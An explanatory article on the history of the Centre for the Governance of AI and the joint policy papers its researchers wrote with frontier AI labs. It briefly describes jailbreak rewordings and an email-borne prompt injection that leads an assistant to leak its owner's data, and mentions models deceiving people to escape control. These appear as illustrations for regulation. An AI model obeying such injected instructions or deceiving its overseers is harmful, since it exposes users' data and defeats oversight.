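# The Centre for the Governance of AI and Its Joint Papers with AI Companies

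## What is the Centre for the Governance of AI, and how did it grow out of Oxford?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit research organisation in London that studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle increasingly capable artificial intelligence. AI governance means the laws, company policies, standards and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded GovAI at the University of Oxford in 2018, and it left the university in 2021. Its staff do research, advise officials and AI companies, and train people who want to enter the field. Between 2018 and 2024, its current and former staff also wrote, organised or co-signed many of the AI governance papers that university researchers published with employees of AI companies.

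GovAI says its research focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems (those that, like chatbots, can do many kinds of task) may pose to security. Most of the work addresses four questions: how developers can decide responsibly what to build and release, how governments can regulate them, what countries can achieve by coordinating, and how access to computing power, or "compute", shapes outcomes. GovAI also supports work on unemployment, inequality and privacy, because it believes that the remedies for these problems and for the security threats overlap. The wide range of publications in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a model of how AI might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker (from 0.15% to 1.0%, on one set of assumptions) and a comparison of what a 100-megawatt data centre would cost in the United States and in the United Arab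 Emirates.

GovAI researchers give advice by answering government consultations, going on secondment to bodies such as Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and commenting on AI companies' safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer defines the level of risk it would find unacceptable and the policies it will follow to stay below that level.

The main training programme is a three-month fellowship in which newcomers carry out a supervised research project. It took 12 people in 2022 and 24 in 2023, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). It then took 36 in 2024 and 81 in 2025, though the director's foreword gives 74 for 2025. Applications rose much faster, from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and about 18,000 in 2025. GovAI also has research scholars in one-year visiting posts, 15 of them in 2025.

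### Some terms

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable general AI models. A joint paper is a governance paper whose authors include both frontier-lab staff and researchers at universities or nonprofits.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and then act on the answer. Longtermism is the view, common within the movement, that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, since far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Many longtermists conclude that preventing human extinction deserves great effort, and many of them consider advanced AI one of its more likely causes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, was GovAI's largest funder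 up to 2024. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

GovAI's own statements show its connection to this community. It announced its departure from Oxford on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and explained there that it had already been thinking about a nonprofit "to support the longtermist AI governance community". The connection goes back to the institute where GovAI began.

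### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005, initially for three years. Its members came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics, and they worked on what they called big-picture questions for human civilisation. In its closing statement, FHI listed effective altruism, longtermism, AI governance and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) among the ideas it had helped to originate.

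*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the fullest inside account. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for most of its existence, writes that the institute usually looked for topics other academics had overlooked, showed that progress on them was possible, attracted able people, and then let the new field develop independently while it moved on to the next one. GovAI fits this description well, although the timing of its departure was determined by a job offer from a company.

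In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI, partly because they could get grants for it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The Oxford group and the founders of at least one future frontier lab had therefore met some seven years before GovAI existed under that name.

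### From Yale to Oxford, 2016 to 2018

GovAI traces its origins to two earlier groups. The first was the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016 and whose founding members included Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director. The second, the Governance of AI Program, started at Oxford in 2017. The Oxford researchers adopted the name "Center for the Governance of AI" in 2018, and GovAI said in its report for that year that the change was partly meant to signal growth. It then had five full-time researchers, two newly hired project managers filling one and a half posts, and a network of affiliates who often visited from institutions such as Yale and ETH Zurich.

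This is why its stated founding date varies. GovAI usually gives 2018, the year it got its name, but Garfinkel wrote at the start of 2026 that it had been founded ten years earlier, counting from the Yale group. The date matters here mainly because some members of the earlier groups left before GovAI had its name.

The centre produced a lot in its first year for such a small staff. Dafoe published a research agenda that tried to list every question in the field that might prove pivotal. Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI strategy. Other members worked on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more, and on a survey of when machine-learning researchers expected AI to outperform people. On its early *About us* web page, GovAI described its subject as the political challenges of "transformative AI", meaning advanced systems whose long-term effects might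 be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. This premise was speculative in 2018, but it explains why the group wanted contact with the companies. If a few firms were going to build such systems, anyone hoping to influence how they did it had to talk to them.

### Why GovAI left the university

By 2020 Dafoe was running GovAI as an associate professor and senior research fellow at FHI, and GovAI listed DeepMind employees among his co-authors for that year. DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, then offered him a senior post. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both appointments, and that GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he had one at Oxford. GovAI chose to leave the university and become an independent nonprofit rather than have Dafoe turn DeepMind down.

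In its announcement, GovAI also said that a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead and that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Both reasons are plausible. GovAI had considered the idea before the offer came, but by its own account the offer prompted the change, and these reasons made it easier to accept.

A freeze on FHI's fundraising and hiring probably also pushed GovAI to leave. FHI later disclosed that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, had imposed the freeze from 2020 onwards. This would have made it hard for GovAI to expand as it planned. GovAI did not mention the freeze when it explained its departure, so the freeze's importance is unclear. GovAI's complaint about overhead may have been a polite reference to it.

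The announcement presented Dafoe as a continuing co-leader, and a reader immediately asked about the conflict of interest. When GovAI relaunched, it described a smaller role for him. Garfinkel led the organisation as acting director, while Dafoe now headed DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance. As GovAI's president, Dafoe advised the staff and collaborated on research. He also sat on its five-member advisory board with Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner.

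GovAI kept several ties to Oxford after becoming independent. Its office was still in the city, in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team. Besides its core staff, GovAI had 18 named affiliates, most of whom worked mainly elsewhere. The GovAI network, meaning everyone who holds or has held a post, fellowship or formal affiliation at GovAI, its predecessor groups or FHI, was thus already much larger than GovAI's staff.

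### A nonprofit inside another charity

GovAI was also not a separate legal entity at first. It worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project and takes legal responsibility for it. At the relaunch GovAI thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism for "temporary fiscal sponsorship"; in later reports it named the sponsor as Effective Ventures. The arrangement lasted about three years, until 2024. During that time GovAI was independent of Oxford, but a charity from the effective altruism movement was legally responsible for it and managed part of its operations.

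GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes the separation. GovAI set up a tax-exempt charity in the United States and a nonprofit company in the United Kingdom, each with its own staff and board. Legally, GovAI is an American charity with a wholly controlled British subsidiary, though many people still think of it as an Oxford centre. It more than doubled its operations staff, in part to take over the work that Effective Ventures had done.

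The advisory board became a formal board of directors with legal duties, and Dafoe and Cotra left it at that point. McCauley, Ord and Toner were joined by Jeffrey Ding, by then a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at Cambridge. The report for 2025 lists the same five directors. Ding had been one of GovAI's early researchers, and three of the five had advised it since the relaunch. GovAI had vetted dozens of candidates for the new seats, but most of the directors it ended up with already knew the organisation.

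FHI closed in the same year, on 16 April 2024, after its faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, an article on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, says the closure appeared to result from the faculty's decisions and quotes Sandberg's harsher phrase, "gradual suffocation by Faculty". Both phrases come from the losing side of the dispute, and Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

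The closure changed little in practice for GovAI, which had been raising its own money and hiring its own staff for more than two years. If it had stayed at Oxford, the freeze and then the end of the contracts would presumably have affected it too. GovAI lost its university status because of the DeepMind offer, but the offer may well have kept it from closing.

### London and growth

In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London. It wanted a larger pool of recruits and to be nearer to policymakers and other organisations in the field. In its report for 2025, GovAI called that year its "first full year as an independent organization", counting from its split with Effective Ventures rather than its departure from Oxford.

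GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visitors, up from about 30 a year earlier and about 20 at the start of 2024. Its research team, which had five people in 2018, grew from 11 to 17 over 2025. Six more people were due to start in January 2026, and GovAI was setting up an office in Washington, where it had run its first American fellowship the previous autumn.

### Leading, brokering and joining a paper

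GovAI can take part in a joint paper in three ways. It leads the paper if it supplies the first or corresponding author. It brokers the paper if its people bring the authors together and help set the direction. It joins the paper if its people contribute but it neither leads nor brokers. The distinction matters because people often credit GovAI with papers that a company led.

GovAI's own lists make the mistake easy to make. GovAI counted more than 60 outputs from January 2023 to March 2024 that its researchers had "authored or contributed to". The list includes *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), whose first author, Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind, although GovAI had named him as an incoming research fellow at its relaunch. It also includes a paper on international institutions whose first author, Lewis Ho, was at Google DeepMind, and the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building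 measures whose first author, Sarah Shoker, was at OpenAI.

GovAI has also claimed less credit than it could. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a widely cited paper, argues for regulating the most capable models. Its first author was Markus Anderljung, a senior member of GovAI's staff, and by the test above GovAI led the paper. Yet GovAI wrote only that several of its researchers "participated in writing" it.

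Brokering is the hardest of the three to establish, because an author list shows who signed a paper but seldom who had the idea or contacted the other participants. The evidence tends to come from the organisations themselves. In its report for 2018, GovAI described *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an early report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI, as "incubated and largely prepared by GovAI/FHI". That is a large claim for a paper signed by people from many institutions, and accepting all of it would require the other participants' recollections.

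## How did joint papers with the labs begin, from 2018 to 2020?

### Malicious uses of AI

On 19 and 20 February 2017 FHI hosted a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) chaired it, and a second Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, helped to organise it. According to CSER, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, counter-terrorism and law enforcement as well as AI. The 36 listed participants included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

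A year later the workshop led to a paper, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which describes the process in an appendix. On the first day, participants heard background talks, then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that someone should write a research agenda and voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable. Brundage and Avin then led the drafting and sent the draft to all attendees and to other specialists. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot trace the paper's ideas to particular people.

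The paper had 26 authors. They came from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for part of the work. The paper lists them in order of contribution, starting with Brundage and Avin, who were both corresponding authors. Seven listed FHI as an affiliation, including Ben Garfinkel in sixth place and Allan Dafoe in seventh. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, which was the only frontier lab with authors on the paper because none of the participants from DeepMind, Google or Microsoft signed it.

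This supports much of GovAI's later claim that "GovAI/FHI" had incubated and largely prepared the paper. FHI hosted the workshop and supplied the first author. But GovAI's claim doesn't mention Cambridge, which supplied the other chair, the second author and two of the three organising institutes. FHI claimed less when it announced the paper, describing it as "involving several of our researchers".

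Brundage and colleagues based their main argument on some general properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and anyone with enough computing power can run many copies. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish them. AI systems can also put distance between attackers and their victims, which makes attackers harder to identify and perhaps more willing to act. The authors expected three changes to follow if nobody built adequate defences.

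First, existing threats would grow. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies a victim and writes a personal message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This works better than sending everyone the same email, but it takes skilled labour. If software can do the research and writing, more people can make such attacks, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort. Second, new threats would appear. Software might be able to steer every drone in a large swarm, which nobody can do by hand. AI systems also have weaknesses of their own. For example, an attacker who alters a few pixels in an image of a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to misread it. Third, the authors expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

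They applied this analysis to three domains of security. Digital security covers attacks on computers and the people who use them, such as automated hacking or imitating someone's voice. Physical security covers attacks with drones, robots and vehicles. In one invented scenario, an attacker hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same model that a ministry uses. The robot follows the ministry's own robots indoors and explodes when it recognises the finance minister. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos. The authors thought these were most dangerous in authoritarian states but also threatened honest public debate in democracies. They considered only technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and left out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers.

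The authors' overall assessment was mixed, though Gizmodo reported that they were "sounding the alarm bells". They expected AI to help defenders too, as it already did in spam filters, and thought large technology companies had reasons to protect their users. They were more pessimistic about manipulation, because they thought it would be much harder to protect people from deception than computers from hacking.

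### How openly should researchers publish?

Two of the paper's four general recommendations were that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and that the discussion should include more kinds of people. The other two were that AI researchers should treat their work as dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm, and that they should borrow methods from fields with more experience of this problem, such as computer security.

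Applied to publishing, this advice was controversial, because machine-learning researchers usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues proposed that the field should study four alternatives to publishing everything:

- Researchers in sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publication and then decide how much to release. A rough description is harder to copy than source code, which in turn is harder to use without a trained model and a tutorial.
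- A company could let customers use a system on its own servers without giving them the code. It could then limit how fast they used it and forbid harmful uses in its terms. The authors called this "central access licensing".
- Organisations that met certain security and ethical standards could share hazardous findings with one another but not with the public.
- The field could adopt practices from other dual-use sciences. Computer security researchers, for example, often give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

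The authors themselves raised objections to withholding research. Openness lets scientists build on each other's work, and a company might cite safety when it really wants to protect its commercial lead. The authors therefore asked anyone who withheld research for security reasons to explain those reasons publicly. They also conceded that secrecy would not stop capable attackers, who could steal the code, though it might help against less skilled ones.

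More fundamentally, some workshop participants thought the greatest danger from AI was the concentration of power, which central access licensing could make worse by leaving a few companies in charge of the most useful systems. The authors acknowledged the danger but replied that they had chosen to address direct misuse rather than threats to the system as a whole. This is a weak answer, because a remedy for misuse can have wider effects, and someone deciding whether to adopt it would need to weigh both. However, the authors had proposed the idea only as a subject for research, and they wrote that they still disagreed among themselves on many points.

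### Checking what AI developers claim

The second paper, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), came out in April 2020. Its first author was again Brundage, who now worked at OpenAI, and it had 59 authors with 30 listed affiliations. The project began in earnest with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, for which the organisers had prepared a white paper on different aspects of trust in AI. Thirty-five people attended, from universities, companies and civil society groups. Specialists then drafted the sections on their own subjects, and five corresponding authors ran the writing and editing.

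The five corresponding authors contributed equally, according to the author note. Brundage and Gretchen Krueger were at OpenAI, and Avin and Haydn Belfield were at Cambridge. Jasmine Wang was at two Montreal institutions and had done part of the work at OpenAI. None of the five listed FHI as an affiliation, but Jade Leung, Carina Prunkl, Brian Tse, Dafoe and Markus Anderljung did. After the corresponding authors, the names are in rough order of contribution. Leung is 14th on the author list, and the other four from FHI are between 38th and 59th. Tse and Garfinkel had attended the workshop, and the authors thank Garfinkel for comments on a draft. This suggests that FHI and GovAI contributed to the paper but did not lead it, and that the main organizers were at OpenAI and Cambridge.

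Anyone relying on GovAI's website would overestimate Oxford's part in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The site's page on the paper says that the FHI staff it lists "contributed equally and are corresponding authors", but the paper's author note contradicts this. Somebody may have adapted the note carelessly for the website. GovAI's catalogue entry for the paper also cuts the list of authors from 59 to 11, keeping all five from FHI but only two of the five corresponding authors.

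The paper responded to a common complaint about AI companies. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them, and critics spoke of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep aircraft safe, rather than the company's publicity about safety.

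As a remedy, the authors proposed verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments that bear on how likely the statements are to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification in computer science, which aims for mathematical proof. "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to test as it stands. A promise to follow published rules on data use is easier to check, if someone can see what the company does with the data.

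The paper recommends ten mechanisms that could make such checks easier. They fall into three groups, because the authors regard an AI system as software run on hardware by people in an institution.

| Group | Mechanism | How it could support a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | An independent auditor sees private information and assesses the developer's claims |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | Testers think like attackers and look for flaws |
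| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Developers reward people who find and report problems |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers tell others when systems behave in unexpected or harmful ways |
| Software | Audit trails | Records show how people built and used a high-stakes system |
| Software | Interpretability | Researchers learn more about how a system works |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical tools back up a promise to protect data |
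| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips isolate a program and its data from intruders |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Developers account in detail for the computing power a project used |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Researchers outside industry can test companies' results |

### An audit, from claim to evidence

Several of these mechanisms could work together in third-party auditing. Suppose a company sells a translation system and says it keeps customers' documents private. A lawyer with a confidential contract cannot check this herself, and the company has good reasons not to show her its servers, which hold trade secrets and other customers' data. The company could instead give an independent auditor secure access.

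The auditor could use a method called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence, which engineers already use to assess safety in aviation, nuclear power and defence. The example's details are hypothetical, but its steps follow that method.

1. The auditor divides the broad claim into narrower ones that could turn out to be false. One might be that the company deletes every document within a day. Another might be that nobody can extract a customer's text from the trained model.
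2. The auditor gathers evidence for each. For deletion this might be the storage records, and for extraction the results of a red team that tried to recover the text.
3. The auditor sets out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The storage records support the first claim only if they cover every server, and the red team's failure supports the second only if the team had enough skill and time. If the company merely asserts one of these points, the auditor treats it as an assumption.
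4. The auditor reports how well the evidence supports the original claim, and may publish the result.

Measuring compute could help here too. If a company owns much more computing power than it says it used on the project, the auditor can ask what it did with the rest.

In 2020 nobody had established how to audit AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues were cautious about recommending it. They described four possible forms, ranging from audits by an independent body with government-backed power to punish to internal audits whose results the company publishes in part. Someone would have to pay for the audits and hold the auditors to account, and they doubted that a general licence for auditors would suit such a varied field. They therefore recommended that a coalition of interested groups set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

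They also acknowledged more general problems with their approach. Narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but the public usually cares more about the broad ones. For example, a company can show that its system passed a particular safety test much more easily than it can show that the system is safe. Even when a check is possible, customers may not ask for it, and people who learn that a claim is false may lack the power to make the company change. For these reasons, the authors wrote that regulation would be necessary and that private auditing should complement rather than replace it. They also warned that competing companies could break antitrust law, which limits collusion between firms, if they shared commercially sensitive information in the name of safety.

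Another criticism was about who took part. Fewer than a third of the workshop participants were women, and the authors wrote that people of colour, people on low incomes and people with disabilities should have been better represented. In response, they added authors with other expertise. They also narrowed the subject over time from trust in general to verifiable claims, partly because of comments from outside reviewers. This made the paper easier to defend, but it did not add the missing views on which claims most needed checking.

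When the paper appeared, OpenAI announced that it "will be looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". This statement barely met the paper's definition of a verifiable claim, because it would be hard to say what could prove it false.

### Teaching machines to cooperate

GovAI had a much larger part in the third paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). Dafoe was the first of only eight authors. The other seven worked at DeepMind, one of them also at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The first draft dates from August 2019, so the collaboration was well under way before GovAI left Oxford. Seminars at GovAI and comments from DeepMind researchers helped the authors develop their ideas. They finished this version in December 2020 for a workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

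The paper is mainly an agenda for technical research. It counts as governance only in a broad sense, since it proposes no rules for companies or governments. It covers situations in which people, machines or organisations could all do better by working together but find it hard to do so. The authors wanted AI researchers to build machines that cooperate well, and tools that help people cooperate, in tasks ranging from merging in traffic to preparing for pandemics.

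They thought the field had paid too much attention to contests. Its best-known successes were in games such as chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss (at least with two players). Such games are convenient to study but unusual. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. They also compared citations in different fields, using keywords as a rough guide. In machine learning, about 10 to 15% of citations to work on interacting agents went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

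Dafoe and colleagues organised the agenda around four capabilities, which they illustrated with self-driving cars. The first is understanding what others want and believe, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. The second is communication, which would let a car warn those behind it of debris on the road. The third is commitment. A driver may make room for another car only if that car's driver can credibly promise to keep moving across the lanes. The fourth is institutions, which include anything from informal norms to a well-designed congestion charge.

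One of the simple games in the paper shows why understanding matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, and each scores 1 if both do. The second player always does better by cooperating, scoring 1 instead of 0 if the first player cooperates and 0.5 instead of 0 otherwise. The first player loses 0.1 if they cooperate and the second player doesn't. If the first player knows the second player's scores, they should cooperate. Otherwise, they may hold back for fear of that small loss, and both players will then score less than they could have.

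The authors called this a "horizontal" problem, one in which several people's interests count and nobody is simply in charge. They called the usual problem in AI alignment "vertical", because a person has authority over a machine. They took each party's basic preferences as given, so solving the horizontal problem would not solve alignment.

One objection is that almost anything could count as research on cooperation. The authors replied that starting a new field means betting on which conversations will be productive, and that a shared name and vocabulary would help people in separate disciplines learn from each other.

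They gave more space to a second objection, that better cooperation can do harm. Members of a cartel, for example, cooperate at the expense of everyone else. A machine that understands people's motives can use that knowledge to threaten them, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Cooperation often depends on punishment, so researchers may struggle to teach machines to cooperate without also teaching them to punish.

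Dafoe and colleagues answered with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit people overall. They gave three arguments. First, cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while the harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. Second, when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, whereas gains in cooperation add up. Third, in both biology and history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, predatory ones.

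The second argument is the weakest. The authors admitted that it works best for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything, and they relied on nuclear deterrence for the destructive cases, where a single failure could outweigh a long period of success. The hypothesis also requires the improvements to be widely shared, and it would offer little reassurance if a few companies or governments had the best cooperative systems. The authors left open how the effects might depend on who holds power, and they suggested looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion, such as proving that one is telling the truth.

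### A workshop, a few drafters and many signatures

The papers of 2018 and April 2020 established a format for joint work with the labs. The organisers held a workshop of about 35 people from companies, universities and nonprofits. A small group then did most of the drafting or editing, collected comments and invited others to contribute. The many authors who signed were listed roughly in order of how much they had done. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was produced differently. A few authors from GovAI and DeepMind wrote it to introduce a workshop that came at the end of the process.

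Many authors had not attended the workshops that led to the papers. Sixteen of the 26 authors in 2018 had been at the Oxford workshop, but only 14 of the 59 in 2020 had been at the San Francisco one. Most people on the later paper therefore joined after the organisers had chosen the subject and held the first discussion. They could still influence the paper, since the specialists wrote their own sections and the scope changed during drafting. But the organisers had the first say over the topic and the guest list, so it matters who arranges a paper as well as who signs it.

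The format made it easier for people with different employers and opinions to publish together, because being listed as an author committed them to little. According to the 2020 author note, authorship was offered to anyone who had contributed substantive ideas or work, including through the workshop or review, and did not imply agreement with the whole paper, except for the five corresponding authors. The 54 other names therefore show that many specialists contributed, but not that they, let alone their employers, supported all ten recommendations.

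## Which papers of 2023 and 2024 did GovAI lead, and what did they propose?

GovAI led *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with 24 authors, and co-led a February 2024 paper about computing power. Its researchers also surveyed experts on what AI companies should do. Staff at Google DeepMind led two more papers that GovAI researchers helped write, one on testing models and one on international institutions. The joint papers of 2018 and 2020 had mostly recommended research and voluntary measures. By 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, several of the same people were discussing what governments should require by law.

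### What counts as frontier AI

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, learn from a broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model might, for instance, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or deceive people to escape their control.

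The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. A program that searches for the most toxic molecules would not count, because its makers would know what it was for and a court could hold them liable more easily. But the definition covers models that turn out to be harmless, since a regulator has to decide which models to inspect before anyone knows what they can do. The authors did not think any model then in use had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but they thought the next generation might.

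"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too vague for a law. It suggests, as one option, covering any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, probably more than any developer had used by then. A regulator can apply such a compute threshold before training starts, and a developer who can afford that much computation can probably also afford to comply with the rules.

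The authors acknowledged weaknesses in the threshold. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, and the threshold might have to fall. Someone could also further train a freely available model that was just below the threshold. Some of the authors preferred a definition based on whether a developer was trying to go beyond existing capabilities. Under that definition, nobody would need to guess how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules applied to it.

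### Three problems for regulators

Many existing and proposed rules for AI apply to particular uses, such as policing or running a power grid. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why such rules would not be enough for frontier models.

They called the first the unexpected capabilities problem. A language model's average error tends to fall smoothly as developers use more data and computation, but researchers have seen particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, appear quite suddenly. (Some researchers dispute this, and an appendix to the paper discusses their criticism.) Testing can find only some of a model's capabilities, because a general model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could check. People also keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release, such as training it further on specialised data, connecting it to a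 search engine, or asking it to reason step by step.

The deployment safety problem arises even when a developer knows what a model can do. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading the message sends its owner's private data to the attacker. Developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones. A model can write persuasive text for a company newsletter or for a propagandist, and the developer never sees the circumstances that distinguish the two.

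The proliferation problem is that a model's capabilities can spread, because its developer may publish it, a rival may reproduce it or a thief may steal it. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted it on several websites in breach of the terms. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took longer to spread, with another group releasing a similarly capable model two years after DeepMind announced its own. The paper warned that its examples were not necessarily typical, and some of them did no harm or were even beneficial.

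Each problem makes the others worse. A company that doesn't know what its model can do doesn't know what to guard against, and it may publish the model, which it cannot undo, before anyone discovers the danger. The paper concluded that regulators should be involved both while a company is developing a model and after its release.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks for regulation, the first of which was safety standards. Hardly any existed for the most advanced models, so the paper suggested that companies try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked could become formal standards and eventually legal duties. Governments could speed this up by funding research on how to test models and by requiring that the AI systems they bought be well tested.

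Next, regulators would need enough information about who was building what. Companies could disclose this voluntarily, or the law could require them to report it and submit to audits. The paper also proposed protecting employees who told the authorities about safety problems. Because the information would be sensitive, regulators should collect no more than they needed and guard it well.

For the third building block, compliance, they described measures from mild to strict. Companies could voluntarily certify that they met the standards. A supervisory authority could publicise violations, impose fines or, in the worst cases, bar a company from the market. The strictest measure would require a company to get a government licence before releasing a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine.

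The company might even need a licence to develop the model. It would then have to show, before training began, that it had assessed the risks and could protect the model from theft. Licences at this stage are less common, but the paper cites precedents. American law requires most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government and accept inspections, and experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

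"Frontier AI Regulation" supported licensing only for the most dangerous activities, and only where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm that other measures could not deal with. It said that requiring licenses for the systems of 2023 might be excessive. It also warned that rules written too early could become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and that regulators without enough expertise would end up depending on the companies they were supposed to supervise.

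### What the standards would require

Anderljung and colleagues then suggested what the first safety standards might contain. Before releasing a model, its developer would assess what dangerous capabilities it had and how reliably people could control it. A capability would count as dangerous only if the model made harm significantly more likely, so repeating easily available information would not count. Outside experts would check the assessment, with enough access, money and time. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, perhaps do a lighter assessment every three months, and be able to withdraw the model quickly.

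The assessment would determine how the developer could release the model. The authors illustrated this with imaginary systems that know some biology.

| Assessed risk to public safety | Imaginary system | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions and some high-school ones | Release it without further restrictions from these rules |
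| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Monitor it carefully and keep the model itself away from high-risk groups, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Check who the users are, prohibit some uses and monitor closely |
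| Severe risk | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Withhold it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

The authors expected stricter standards to follow for the most capable models. A developer might have to avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, for example by limiting how much more computation a new model used than the largest model already known to be safe.

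This was detailed enough to help people drafting rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper on how to regulate frontier AI, cites it for an overview of requirements a law could impose on developers. But the earlier paper still lacked the hardest part, a reliable test for deciding which row of the table a model belonged in. Its authors acknowledged that methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities were at an early stage.

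They could at least show that many experts liked the general approach. They cited a survey with 51 respondents, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), in which GovAI researchers asked about 50 statements on what "AGI labs" should do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The results that Anderljung and colleagues reported were strikingly one-sided:

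| What AGI labs should do | Somewhat or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release | 98% |
| Commission outside audits of their models, and red teaming | 98% |
| Monitor how people use released systems and with what effects | 98% |
| Keep testing for dangerous capabilities after release | 97% |
| Assess risks before training | 94% |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 93% |
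| Commission outside audits of how they govern themselves | 87% |
| Give independent researchers access to released models through an online interface | 84% |

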